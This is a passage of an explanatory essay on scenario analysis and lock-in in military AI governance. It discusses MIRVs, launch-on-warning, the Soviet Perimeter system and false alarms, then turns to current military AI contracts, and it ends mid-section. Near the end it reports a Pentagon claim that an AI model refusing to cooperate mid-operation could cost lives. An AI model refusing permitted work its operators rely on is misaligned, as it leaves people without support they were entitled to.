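# Scenario analysis for military AI governance: finding the paths that lead to nuclear escalation or bioweapons use

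## Scenario analysis, path dependence and regret

Scenario analysis is a method of planning for futures that nobody can predict with confidence. Analysts write out several courses of events, look for the points where someone could still choose differently, and ask which present choices would still make sense in each. Military AI governance covers the laws, agreements, purchasing rules and operating procedures by which states control how their armed forces use artificial intelligence. In this field, analysts use the method mainly to study two outcomes: a nuclear exchange that at least one side did not intend, and the use of biological weapons. Statistics help little with either, because no nuclear exchange has ever taken place and there is little data on biological attacks.

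### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes a course of events to help people prepare for a possible future, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen, often with a probability. Forecasters who make many predictions, such as a 10 per cent chance of war next year, can check their accuracy against events. The writer of a scenario in which a false radar reading leads to war claims only that war could start that way, and the scenario fails if it leaves readers no better prepared.

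*Global-Change Scenarios*, the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's guide to the method, ranks statements about the future by the confidence behind them. Predictions and forecasts rank highest, projections (which hold only under stated assumptions) rank lower, and scenarios usually rank last. The guide also requires a scenario to be likely enough to justify the time that busy people spend on it. Choosing which scenarios to write therefore still involves judgements of probability, which often go unstated.

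*Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) found that definitions of "scenario" in the planning literature overlap a good deal, although scholars have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what the word means. Spaniol and Rowland searched for sentences that begin "a scenario is" or "scenarios are", and counted the words in the 77 definitions they kept. The definitions commonly describe a scenario as a possible and plausible narrative about the future and forces outside the planner's control, and as one of a set of meaningfully different alternatives. Most of the texts came from a single school of planning, which probably makes the agreement look stronger than it is. The requirement of a set is still worth keeping, because people easily come to treat a single scenario as a prediction.

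Scenario analysis grew out of nuclear planning. Armies had long trained officers with war games, and in the 1940s and 1950s researchers extended these games to political crises, chiefly at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close ties to the Air Force. Nuclear weapons had made diplomatic failure more dangerous, and no one had experience of a nuclear crisis. Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at RAND who also drew up a 44-step ladder of escalation, wrote hypothetical accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and unfold. The humorist Leo Rosten apparently suggested the name "scenario", an old film term that Hollywood had replaced with "screenplay". According to Spaniol and Rowland, Kahn is said to have liked the term because it emphasised creating a story over making a forecast.

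Kahn helped found the Hudson Institute, a think tank, in 1961. Its paper *The Use of Scenarios* describes a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events with branching points that depend on critical choices, and says it is "not used as a predictive device". The paper argues that critics who find scenarios divorced from reality should attack the particular scenario rather than the method, since history produces sequences of events that most observers would have found implausible. This is a fair answer, but relying on it is dangerous because it could excuse any scenario. The paper partly guards against this by requiring that a scenario meant to convince planners start from a reasonable version of the present, and that the people in it behave roughly as planners expect.

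Scenario exercises sometimes reveal simple facts that planners have missed. In a 1960s exercise about a Soviet invasion of Iran, a participant realised that an American response could draw on ten times as much local jet fuel as planners had thought, because Iranian households cooked and heated with kerosene, an acceptable substitute. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program cites this as an example of an insight gained by examining present conditions closely.

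The oil company Royal Dutch Shell used scenarios for business strategy from the early 1970s, and the 1973 oil shock drew other firms' attention to the method. *Scenario planning*, the research institute SRI's account of its own role, lists Shell, ARCO and DuPont among the corporations that used SRI's version. Governments adopted the method for climate policy and other long-range problems. The evidence that it improves decisions is still mostly anecdotal, and much of it comes from Shell.

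The case for scenario analysis rests on deep uncertainty. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) use the term for situations where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the best model linking actions to consequences or the likelihood of future events. They argue that the usual approach of making a prediction and acting on it works well when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, it tends to produce gridlock, because people fight over the projection, or overconfidence, because they choose a plan that fails if the projection is wrong. AI in nuclear warning looks like a case of deep uncertainty. One analyst might expect better data to prevent false alarms, while another expects faster data to leave leaders less time to think, so they disagree about the model even before they estimate any probabilities.

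### Path dependence

A decision point is a period when an actor can still choose between courses that lead to different futures. It can stay open for years or close almost at once, and path dependence explains much of the difference. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, warns that many writers use the term loosely to mean that history matters. He reserves it for processes in which each step in one direction makes further steps in that direction more probable, because changing course becomes harder.

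A standard illustration uses an urn with one red ball and one blue ball. Draw a ball without looking, put it back together with another ball of the same colour, and repeat. The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and the chance of red is 2/3. After two red draws it is 3/4, and after three it is 4/5. The first red draw therefore raised the chance by about 17 percentage points, the second by about 8 and the third by 5. In general, if *b* of the *n* balls in the urn are blue, drawing a red one raises the chance of red by

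*b* / (*n*(*n* + 1)).

When the urn holds 100 balls, half of them red, one more red draw raises the chance that the next ball is red by only about half a percentage point. The share of red therefore settles, and it can settle anywhere from almost none to almost all. Interfering to get a mostly red urn works best at the beginning. Forcing the first draw to be red raises the expected final share of red from one half to two thirds, while forcing a red draw when the urn holds 100 balls hardly changes it.

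The urn cannot show that the order of events matters, a limitation that writers often miss. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, points out that the next draw depends on how many balls of each colour have come out, not on their order. Three reds followed by a blue leave the same urn as a blue followed by three reds, and the two sequences are equally likely (1/20 each). Political scientists usually mean something stronger by path dependence. They would expect a ministry that buys software first and writes the rules for its use afterwards to reach a different outcome from one that does the same two things in the opposite order, and they may well be right.

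Page also shows that self-reinforcement is not enough to make early choices decisive. In one variant of the urn, drawing either colour makes that colour more likely, but brown gets a far bigger boost than maroon and always takes over eventually, whatever the early draws. Page compares this to the settlement of the American West, where farmers, ranchers and gold-seekers affected which region filled up first, but the expansion itself might have happened whatever the order. Military AI could be similar. If its advantages are large enough, all paths lead to heavy use, and early choices affect only the timing and form of that use. Anyone who claims that an early decision matters in the long run therefore needs evidence that a different outcome was possible.

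A theorem makes this demand precise. If a system has a finite number of states, the rules for moving between them never change, and it can get from any state to any other, then its long-run behaviour is the same wherever it starts. Anyone who claims that history matters permanently therefore has to say which of these conditions fails. A large nuclear exchange breaks the third, because no route leads back to the world before it. It is harder to say which condition fails for a software contract, since a ministry can in principle cancel one.

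Money and habit are the usual reasons cancelling is hard. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models agents who choose between technologies that improve as more agents adopt them. Chance events can commit an economy to a technology that may not be the efficient one and that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily dislodge. This is lock-in, where leaving a path would take more money or effort than the actors on it will spend. Pierson draws four sources of lock-in from Arthur's work: high set-up costs, learning, the benefits of coordinating with other users, and expectations about what others will adopt.

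All four have counterparts in defence. The first is sunk cost. Once a ministry has paid for data centres and integration, keeping that system running is cheap compared with buying a new one. The officials who approved the spending may also be slow to write it off, even though money already spent should not count in the decision. The second is learning, as operators and commanders become skilled with the new system and lose their skill at the old procedure. The third is supplier dependence. Once data formats, interfaces and maintenance contracts all fit one company's product, replacing the product means replacing them too.

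Rivals who copy each other add a pressure that no single ministry controls. Each side adopts a system partly because it expects the other to, and each adoption confirms that expectation. Neither side can then give up its system unilaterally without fearing that it will fall behind. Page says the build-up of offensive forces has extremely powerful increasing returns, but argues that even there the process happens because choosing one option rules out others. In military AI, for example, money spent on an automated system can't be used to train human analysts.

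Pierson tries to answer an objection to the path dependence literature from the economists Liebowitz and Margolis. They hold that path dependence matters only where someone could have known better at the time, and that such cases are rare because investors profit from spotting the option that is better in the long run. Pierson replies that politics corrects mistakes less well than markets do, because it has less competition, shorter time horizons and institutions biased towards the status quo. This seems right for defence, where a government is often the only buyer, few firms can supply it, and a system may never face its real test. But a mistake that nobody could have foreseen still offers no guidance to policy, and Pierson grants that for policymakers an avoidable mistake is probably the right standard. Scenarios are valuable largely because, if analysts can describe a bad outcome before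 a ministry signs a contract, the ministry can no longer call that outcome unforeseeable.

### Regret and irreversible harm

To compare choices across scenarios, analysts need a measure of how badly a choice turned out. Regret is the loss from a choice in a given future, minus the loss from the best choice for that future. Write *L*(*a*, *s*) for the loss when an actor takes action *a* and the world turns out to be *s*. Then

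*R*(*a*, *s*) = *L*(*a*, *s*) − min *L*(*a′*, *s*),

where the minimum runs over all the actions *a′* that were available.

In an invented example, a ministry can field an AI warning tool now or wait for two more years of trials. If the tool is sound, fielding it leads to a loss of 10 units and waiting leads to a loss of 15, so waiting carries a regret of 5. If the tool has a fault that appears only in a crisis, the loss from waiting is still 15, but the loss from fielding is 1,000, so fielding carries a regret of 985. Regret suits deep uncertainty because calculating it requires no probability for either case. Regret tables and robust decision making, which test choices against many futures, build on regret.

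Irreversible harm matters because later decisions cannot limit the loss. If the ministry found the fault in peacetime and could switch the tool off, the loss would stop at the damage so far plus the losses from switching back, perhaps 40 units in total, for a regret of 25. Switching the tool off after a nuclear exchange would not undo the harm. A high-regret outcome is one so harmful and so hard to reverse that people would judge the choices leading to it to be serious mistakes. Lock-in differs from irreversible harm because a state can leave a locked-in path if it is willing to accept the losses from switching. The two are dangerous together when those losses keep a state on a path until the irreversible harm occurs.

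Regret counts only the harm that a different choice would have avoided, so the scenario with the most deaths need not be the one with the most regret. If war comes in some scenario whatever the ministry does, and with the same losses, every action has zero regret there. If an analyst treats the loss from nuclear war as infinite, every action that could lead to an avoidable nuclear war has infinite regret, and the analyst can no longer use regret to rank a slightly risky choice against a reckless one. Regret also ignores likelihood, so an absurd scenario can dominate the comparison once it is on the list, and analysts still have to judge which scenarios deserve attention.

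### Three places for AI, and the human in the loop

AI enters military affairs in three places, and they raise different problems.

A decision-support system is software that gives assessments, forecasts or recommendations to the person making a decision. It might merge sensor data, propose targets or estimate what an opponent will do next. It influences events by affecting what that person believes, and does not fire weapons itself.

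Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. The danger comes from the attack itself and from how quickly two such weapons might respond to each other.

NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) is the people and systems that warn of an attack, decide on a response and transmit the orders. The term refers to a setting, while the other two refer to kinds of machine, so the categories overlap. For example, a program that helps a warning centre interpret radar returns is decision support inside NC3. This overlap deserves more attention than it tends to get, because a government can keep a promise that no machine will launch a nuclear weapon and still let software shape nearly everything its leader knows when deciding whether to launch.

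Governments often answer such worries by promising a human in the loop, which means that the machine cannot complete a certain action until a person approves it. (A human "on the loop" watches and can intervene, but the machine proceeds without approval.) If the equipment and procedures work, the action cannot happen without a human step, and the person who took that step can be identified.

A promise of human approval does not guarantee that the person has enough time, a second source of information, the standing to refuse, or good judgement. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can turn approval into a formality, especially after the machine has been right for a long time. If a system produces *f* false alarms and the officer rejects a share *c* of them, then *f*(1 − *c*) get through, which is one in ten if the officer rejects nine in ten.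 *c* is likely to fall if the officer sees only the data that misled the software. People can also reject a correct warning. Most importantly, the promise covers only one action at one moment, and leaves open who chose the sensors, who set the threshold for an alarm, and who dismissed the staff who used to check.

### From a purchase to a crisis

The following chain is invented, but every link in it is an ordinary decision.

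1. A defence ministry buys software that merges radar and satellite data, to save its analysts time. It could insist on open data formats and keep the older procedure running alongside. Both cost money, and it does neither.
2. The software performs well for three years. The ministry closes the team that made the same assessments by hand.
3. A rival fields a similar system and can now react faster. The ministry responds by sending the software's output directly to its nuclear warning centre, a use that nobody tested when they bought it.
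4. During a border dispute the rival moves missiles in a pattern absent from the data on which the supplier trained the software. The screen shows a high probability that an attack is coming. The duty officer has to approve any alert, so there is a human in the loop, but she has eight minutes and no second source. She approves.
5. The rival's commanders detect the alert and face the same choice with less time.

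A story like this is persuasive partly because it is detailed, which is a reason for caution. If each of the five steps had even odds given the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 3% chance of happening. An analyst would work backwards through the story rather than present it as a forecast, asking who could have chosen differently at each step and what that would have required. Stopping at step 5 requires two hostile governments to trust each other within minutes, and stopping at step 3 requires the ministry to accept a disadvantage against its rival. Stopping at step 1 would have required a contract clause and the salaries of a small team. The closure of that team at step 2 is also a signpost, an observable event that shows which scenario is unfolding, and it would appear in a staffing plan years before any crisis.

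## Past weapons decisions that became hard to reverse

The ministry in that chain is fictional, so its story is not evidence that real governments get stuck this way. Nuclear weapons offer the closest real cases, because archives now hold much of what officials wrote while they were deciding. In these cases, we look for decision points that narrow later options, which political scientists call critical junctures.

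To trace a decision that became hard to reverse, a researcher asks what a government decided, which alternatives its officials had, what later made the choice harder to reverse, and what (if anything) undid it. Asking about alternatives guards against hindsight, since an option counts only if somebody with influence proposed it at the time. It is harder to establish what made a choice difficult to reverse, since a government may keep a weapon for decades simply because it still wants it, which is not lock-in. Better evidence of lock-in would be a leader who wanted to reverse the decision, had the authority to do so, and kept it in place anyway.

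### Missiles with several warheads

In the 1960s American engineers developed the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), which lets one missile carry several nuclear warheads to different targets. President Johnson authorised the programme in January 1965, largely because officials expected Soviet missile defences to grow and wanted enough warheads to overwhelm them. Kieninger (2016) uses American archives to trace the decision in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*.

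MIRVs give an advantage to the side that strikes first. When every missile carries one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for each one it destroys on the ground. With eight warheads per missile and two aimed at each silo, one missile can destroy up to four. In June 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, received a forecast that 400 large Soviet missiles could carry 3,200 accurate warheads by 1978, about three for each of the 1,054 American missiles in silos. The Department of Defense's official history describes the same danger, that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles could wipe out the American land-based force in a surprise attack.

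Governments could verify a ban on MIRVs, multiple warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target, only until flight testing was complete. Satellites and radar could observe the tests, but once a missile had passed them, nobody could count its warheads without on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven tests of MIRVs on its Minuteman missile and had scheduled 21 more for the following year. Senator Edward Brooke had already urged Nixon to propose a moratorium on testing. Gerard Smith, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted both sides to "stop where we are", with no MIRVs and no missile defences. Two of Kissinger's staff came to support Smith's idea, and the Secretary of Defense also supported it for a few months.

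Nixon forbade Smith to present it. In April 1970, with Congress pressing for a ban, the White House did offer one, but on terms that Kissinger expected Moscow to reject. The offer required on-site inspections and banned MIRV testing, which the Soviet Union had not yet begun, but let both sides produce MIRVs. The Soviet counter-offer banned production and deployment but allowed testing. The United States finished testing that summer. After that, a ban on flight tests alone would have kept the Soviet Union from developing a technology that the United States already had.

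Washington faced the consequences in May 1973, when the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, refused Kissinger's request for a freeze on testing MIRVs on land-based missiles. Soviet tests began that summer. Kissinger had warned a colleague beforehand of "an unbelievable strategic problem" if Soviet MIRVs stayed unlimited, and by August he was privately calling the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". At Vladivostok in November 1974, the two sides agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed launchers each, far more than the Soviet Union then had. Kissinger later wrote in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* that the Soviets had since passed the limit of 1,000 that Washington had thought intolerable in 1974.

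The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 removed most of the original reason for MIRVs by limiting each side to two defensive sites, but the arms race did not slow (Arms Control Wonk, 2016). Path dependence is a plausible explanation for why MIRVs outlasted that reason, although officials may simply have found other uses for them.

Kissinger came close to apologising at a press briefing on 3 December 1974, when he said he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. The remark is mostly quoted second-hand, as in Michael Krepon's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), which places the briefing in Vladivostok. That is probably wrong, because the summit there ended on 24 November and *National Security Council Meeting* (Kissinger, 1974), an agenda for President Ford, has Kissinger briefing in the White House on 2 December.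 The wording can be checked in *The Vladivostok accord* (Kissinger, 1974), which appears to be the same briefing, printed in the journal *Survival*.

The quotation is better supported than the regret it expresses. Krepon cites a memo of 13 July 1970 in which Kissinger explained to Nixon how American missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union followed with MIRVs of its own. Kissinger had thought about the implications and accepted them. In 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs, but he also expressed scepticism about the SALT II treaty, which would have limited them. A critic complained of this combination in the Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist*.

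MIRVs therefore meet the standard that Pierson took from his critics, since people at the time foresaw the harm. But Nixon was not locked in during 1969. He chose MIRVs because he wanted an American lead and they seemed to offer one. Lock-in came later, and Arthur's increasing returns describe only part of it. Each American test made the next step easier, but the larger change was that completing the test programme irreversibly removed the easy way to verify a ban.

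It is unclear how much harm the decision did. Kieninger concedes that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's proposal. "The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't", an article he cites by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, suggests that the danger to American silos may have been smaller than Washington feared. By 2014 the Air Force had partly reversed the decision by cutting every Minuteman back to one warhead, but American and Russian submarine missiles still carry several.

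### Launching on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first enemy warhead lands. "Launch under attack" often means the same thing, though some officers used it for a launch that waited for firmer confirmation. A collection of declassified papers from the National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental research group, covers the idea from the late 1950s into the Reagan years, but no single document in it contains the decision.

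Officials objected early to launching missiles on warning of an attack. Around 1960 a White House planning board noted that missiles, unlike bombers, cannot turn back, and judged it essential to avoid launching them on a false warning. A witness recalled Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, telling an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he held the job, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles so that enough would survive an attack. In 1970 the arms negotiator Paul Nitze said a country with vulnerable silos had to choose between building a force able to strike first, adopting launch on warning, and moving its missiles to sea. He called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but admitted that the United States might be forced into it.

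The equipment for launch on warning arrived piece by piece. The Air Force could fire its first Minuteman missiles within thirty seconds of an order once they were on normal alert. Satellites that went into service in the early 1970s could give nearly half an hour's notice of an attack by Soviet land-based missiles. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 who later criticised launch on warning, recalled practising it a hundred times, several years before it entered the war plan as a formal option.

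It did so on 1 October 1979. A Pentagon study had observed the year before that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes but should not, as a matter of policy, have to. Defense officials accepted the option as an "interim measure" until they could make the missiles less vulnerable. Lieutenant Colonel William Odom of the White House staff asked them to cancel the option, arguing that the warning system was "just not good enough" and that the missiles would hit empty silos. His memo probably went no further than his boss, and in the 1980s planners extended the interim measure from Minuteman missiles to bombers and submarines.

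The next development is the closest of these cases to increasing returns. In 1981 a Pentagon report examined an attack that opened with submarine missiles. It assumed 3.5 minutes between the first missile breaking the surface and the strikes on American command centres, and concluded that the chance of carrying out a launch under attack was "extremely low". The Reagan administration responded by spending more on NC3. Evidence that launch under attack did not work was thus used to justify investing in it, and each improvement made the option more usable and therefore harder to give up. The Soviet Union was also moving towards rapid launch. President Carter had received an intelligence report that as much as 70 per cent of the Soviet land-based force could be ready to launch in about three minutes.

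George W. Bush, as a candidate, said that keeping so many weapons on high alert risked accidental launches. Barack Obama called for nuclear planning to depend less on launch under attack. Both had the authority to change the posture, but neither did. The National Security Archive suggests they may have wanted to avoid a fight with the Pentagon. That looks like lock-in, but later presidents may instead have decided that the risk was worth taking to keep Moscow unsure whether American missiles would still be in their silos if it attacked. Officials from Kissinger to Reagan's advisers had valued that uncertainty.

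The two American cases are also connected, because fear of accurate Soviet MIRVs was one of the main reasons for wanting to launch American missiles before Soviet warheads landed. A state that had banned MIRVs in 1969 might still have built the satellites, but it would have been under less pressure to act on their data.

### Perimeter

Soviet planners worried that a sudden strike could kill the country's leaders before anyone ordered retaliation. In the 1970s they began designing Perimeter, a system known informally as the Dead Hand. Blair (1993) explained how it worked in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drawing mainly on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it.

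1. In a crisis the general staff sends a message to a radio station, including part of the codes that unlock the missiles. From then on the station can act without the general staff.
2. Equipment at the station watches for a break in communications with the general staff and for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If it registers both, it composes a launch order and transmits it to special rockets as far as 600 miles away.
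4. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and broadcast the order straight to the missiles, which can fire without any action by their local crews.

On 13 November 1984, the Soviet military tested the chain by launching a communications rocket from Kapustin Yar and a missile from Kazakhstan. The missile flew to a target area in Kamchatka.

Accounts differ on how much the people at the station could decide. Blair wrote that a small team carried out mechanical procedures and that everything else was automatic. Daily Kos (2009), apparently relaying the journalist David Hoffman, describes three or four officers in a buried bunker with a checklist and the power to launch. They had to confirm that the general staff had activated the system, that communications with the leadership had been lost, and that sensors had detected nuclear strikes. On this account, planners drew up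 a fully automatic version but dropped it as too risky. A West Hawaii Today (2012) article on Valery Yarynich, the colonel responsible for making the system work, also calls it only partially automatic. All of this rests on what insiders chose to tell outsiders years later. If the second account is right, keeping a crew was the most important decision.

The serious argument for such a system is that a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow can wait out an ambiguous warning, instead of having to decide at once for fear of losing the missiles. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, expect states that doubt their ability to retaliate to accept riskier automation, as the Soviet Union seems to have done. The system is dangerous because it relies on its designers having thought of every cause of lost communications and ground tremors other than a nuclear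 attack. Sending orders past the local crews also removes people who might hesitate. A general quoted in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) remembered that Brezhnev trembled when the time came to press a button during a 1972 exercise, and asked whether it was definitely an exercise.

Perimeter remained in place after the Soviet Union collapsed. Blair reported in 1993 that Russia was still paying to modernise it. He thought that removing it would take more than a presidential order, because it would disturb relations between civilian and military leaders. He said the same of the American counterpart, under which senior commanders held advance authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Secrecy probably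 helped both arrangements survive, since governments cannot bargain over something they do not know about. However, the evidence for lock-in is weaker here than for launch on warning, because there is no known case of a Russian leader who wanted to scrap Perimeter and failed.

### The withdrawals of 1991

Leaders do sometimes give up whole classes of weapons. Nixon, who protected MIRVs in 1969, renounced American biological weapons in the same year. The largest nuclear example is the removal of most tactical weapons, which have shorter ranges and are meant for use on or near a battlefield. During the Cold War both sides had spread thousands of nuclear shells, mines, depth charges and short-range missiles among ordinary army and navy units. Removing them looked difficult because the units trained with them and many of America's allies regarded them as a pledge of protection.

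On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, announced similar steps on 5 October, and neither leader waited for a treaty.

The weapons had lost much of their purpose. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July, and many of the short-range missiles in western Germany could now reach little except other parts of a united Germany. Keeping Soviet warheads where they were had also become frightening. During the August coup, plotters cut off Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea, and according to The Moscow Times, a KGB general told the officers carrying Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase to stay put and keep quiet. Several republics with warheads on their soil were about to leave the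 union. Both governments also gave up little, because they kept their long-range missiles, and they avoided a long argument over inspections.

Without verification, other governments still can't confirm how many tactical nuclear weapons Russia kept. In 2023, Russia announced that it had moved some to Belarus.

Bush's speech also took American bombers off alert, along with missiles already due for retirement, but left the rest of the Minuteman force ready to launch. Amid the same improvement in relations, he gave up nuclear artillery but mostly kept prompt launch. Lower tension was probably necessary for reversing these policies, but it was not enough. The two were probably treated differently because nuclear artillery no longer had a military purpose, while prompt launch still appeared to protect missiles in silos whose locations were known.

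### Three false alarms

The United States added launch on warning to its war plan less than six weeks before a false alarm on 9 November 1979. Screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live computers. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes, although some fighters had already taken off.

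On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five missiles launched from the United States. It had misidentified sunlight on clouds as rocket flames. US-Soviet relations were very poor, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm to his superiors. He later said that he distrusted the system, that ground radar had confirmed nothing, and that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

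On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket off Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the operators. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on, possibly for the first time in an alert, and within minutes tracking data showed the rocket heading away from Russia. Analysts disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

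Four conditions helped: time to look again, a second source of data, low tension, and a person willing to doubt the machine. Not all four had to be present. Tension was high in 1983, so more depended on Petrov's willingness to doubt the machine. In 1995, good relations made an attack hard to believe even before the tracking data ruled it out.

Horowitz and colleagues argue that well-designed AI automation can process warnings faster and leave leaders more minutes to decide. But the history of launch on warning suggests that leaders may not keep that extra time. Better satellites and communications also saved minutes, and planners used those minutes to make a prompt launch practicable. A government that wants its leader to have the extra time would have to write a delay into its launch procedures.

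AI could make the second source of data more or less useful, depending on how engineers connect it. In a Cold War study reproduced by the National Security Archive, analysts at the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas called the chance of matching false alarms from two systems that measure different things "infinitesimal". This is true only if the systems fail independently. In that case, if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm during a shift, the chance of both is one in a million. But if both feeds pass through one program that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing the same false attack in each, the chance of matching false alarms rises about a hundredfold. In 1979 the fault was in the shared computers, and the officers got around it by going back to the sensors. Software that points out disagreements between sensors would make such a check easier, but software that merges their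 data into a single score could make it impossible unless someone keeps the separate feeds on another screen.

Software can do little to reduce political tension, and could increase it if each side believes that the other now reacts faster. It is also poor at the kind of reasoning Petrov described, which depended on knowing how wars start. Horowitz and colleagues note that automated systems lack the human ability to interpret an event in its wider context.

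Automation bias threatens the last condition, a person willing to doubt the machine. Petrov already distrusted his system, which was new, but officers will probably check a trusted one less. A more accurate system can therefore leave a government slightly worse off. In an invented example, an old system gives 10 false alarms and officers catch 90 per cent of them, so one gets through. A better system gives only 2, but officers catch 40 per cent, so 1.2 get through.

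### How far the comparison holds

Every known false alarm ended without a nuclear launch, so there is no case that ended badly to compare them with, and the four conditions are only plausible explanations. Petrov's role is easy to exaggerate, since his job was to report and he had no power to launch. His superiors might have doubted the warning too, and the account of his reasoning is his own, given years later.

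The record is also incomplete. Blair wrote a study of command failures and launch on warning for the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, and the Pentagon classified it so highly that the National Security Archive has been unable to find a copy. Soviet thinking on launch on warning is largely undocumented. Alarms that never became public may have come closer to disaster than these three, or there may have been dozens of trivial ones, which would make these three look less worrying.

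People study MIRVs because so many came to regret them. A fairer sample of cases would include Safeguard, the American missile defence system that Nixon promoted in the same months. By 1970 it had most of the ingredients of lock-in. It had a budget and the support of the president and the Pentagon, and it had survived in the Senate by a single vote in August 1969. But the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited it, and the United States closed its only site in 1976. Safeguard was expensive and of doubtful use, and satellites could easily see its huge radars, which made a limit on it easy to check.

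The nuclear cases are relevant to AI even though software is easier to change than a missile, because hardware was rarely the main obstacle to reversing those decisions. A maintenance crew can take warheads off a missile, and a president can delete an option from a war plan. The lasting obstacles were the drills, the plans built around a fast response, and the fear of what the other side would do. A ministry can restore last month's version of an AI system in an afternoon, but that doesn't bring back the analysts who used to do the work by hand. Frequent updates also create a problem that missiles did not have, because a system that changes every month never builds up a record of how its current version behaves in a crisis.

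Limits on military AI would be harder to verify than a MIRV ban would have been in 1969. Negotiators then had about a year in which a ban could be checked, because flight tests are visible from a long way off. A defence ministry can test a new warning model in a server room, out of sight of satellites, so an agreement to limit such software would need inspections, or some substitute for them, from the beginning.

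## What current military AI programmes and agreements show

Inspectors would need to know what to look for, but outsiders know little about the AI that armed forces already use. The best public evidence concerns intelligence work and targeting in conventional wars, which officers, companies and courts have all described. Most work on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is secret, so the public evidence about it consists mostly of official promises. That evidence doesn't show whether armed forces use AI heavily in nuclear warning or hardly at all.

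Even solid evidence that a force uses a system does not show that the force is locked into it. As with the nuclear cases, the clearest test is what happens when a government tries to leave a path. Something close to this happened in 2026 between the United States and one of its own suppliers.

### Documented use and claims

The American record is the fullest. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that in mid-2025 the Pentagon signed separate contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American developers of large AI models (Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic). By March 2026 it had given such tools to millions of personnel. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company's model Claude was "extensively deployed" for work such as intelligence analysis, modelling and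 simulation. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) As a supplier, Anthropic has reasons to stress how much the Pentagon relies on it. But the Pentagon later told a court that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, which supports Amodei's main point that Claude was in extensive use.

Reports about particular operations are weaker evidence. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's article *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Sullivan mentions reports that Claude was used when the American campaign against Iran began at the end of February. Neither account explains what Claude did, and "use" could mean anything from summarising intercepted messages to choosing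 targets, which carry very different risks.

The evidence on Russia consists mostly of its own claims. In October 2025 Vladimir Putin announced a successful test of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead. Outsiders cannot confirm to what extent it would steer itself, or whether Russia could recall it. For conventional weapons, activists say that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but not yet on a large scale, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

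China's military writers have long discussed "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is used throughout planning, sensing and weapons. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese armed forces describe work on satellites and radars that would let China launch on warning. If this is right, China is building a fast warning system, which is where military planners would be most tempted to use AI. But the assessment comes from a rival, and it covers China's nuclear posture rather than the software that supports it.

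At a United Nations debate on 19 October 2026, India's delegate said that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*. The statement commits India to a principle but does not show what its warning centres have installed.

### How a choice hardens

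Supplier dependence is the most familiar mechanism. In *Four AI Policy Choices Policymakers Can't Afford to Get Wrong*, Plummer (2025) points out that states at first monopolised the production of nuclear weapons, but a handful of companies now train the leading AI models and the American government takes what they make. Plummer, a former Pentagon official, expects relying heavily on these companies to speed up adoption but leave the government dependent on firms whose incentives differ from its own. Building models inside the armed forces would avoid this dependence but be much slower.

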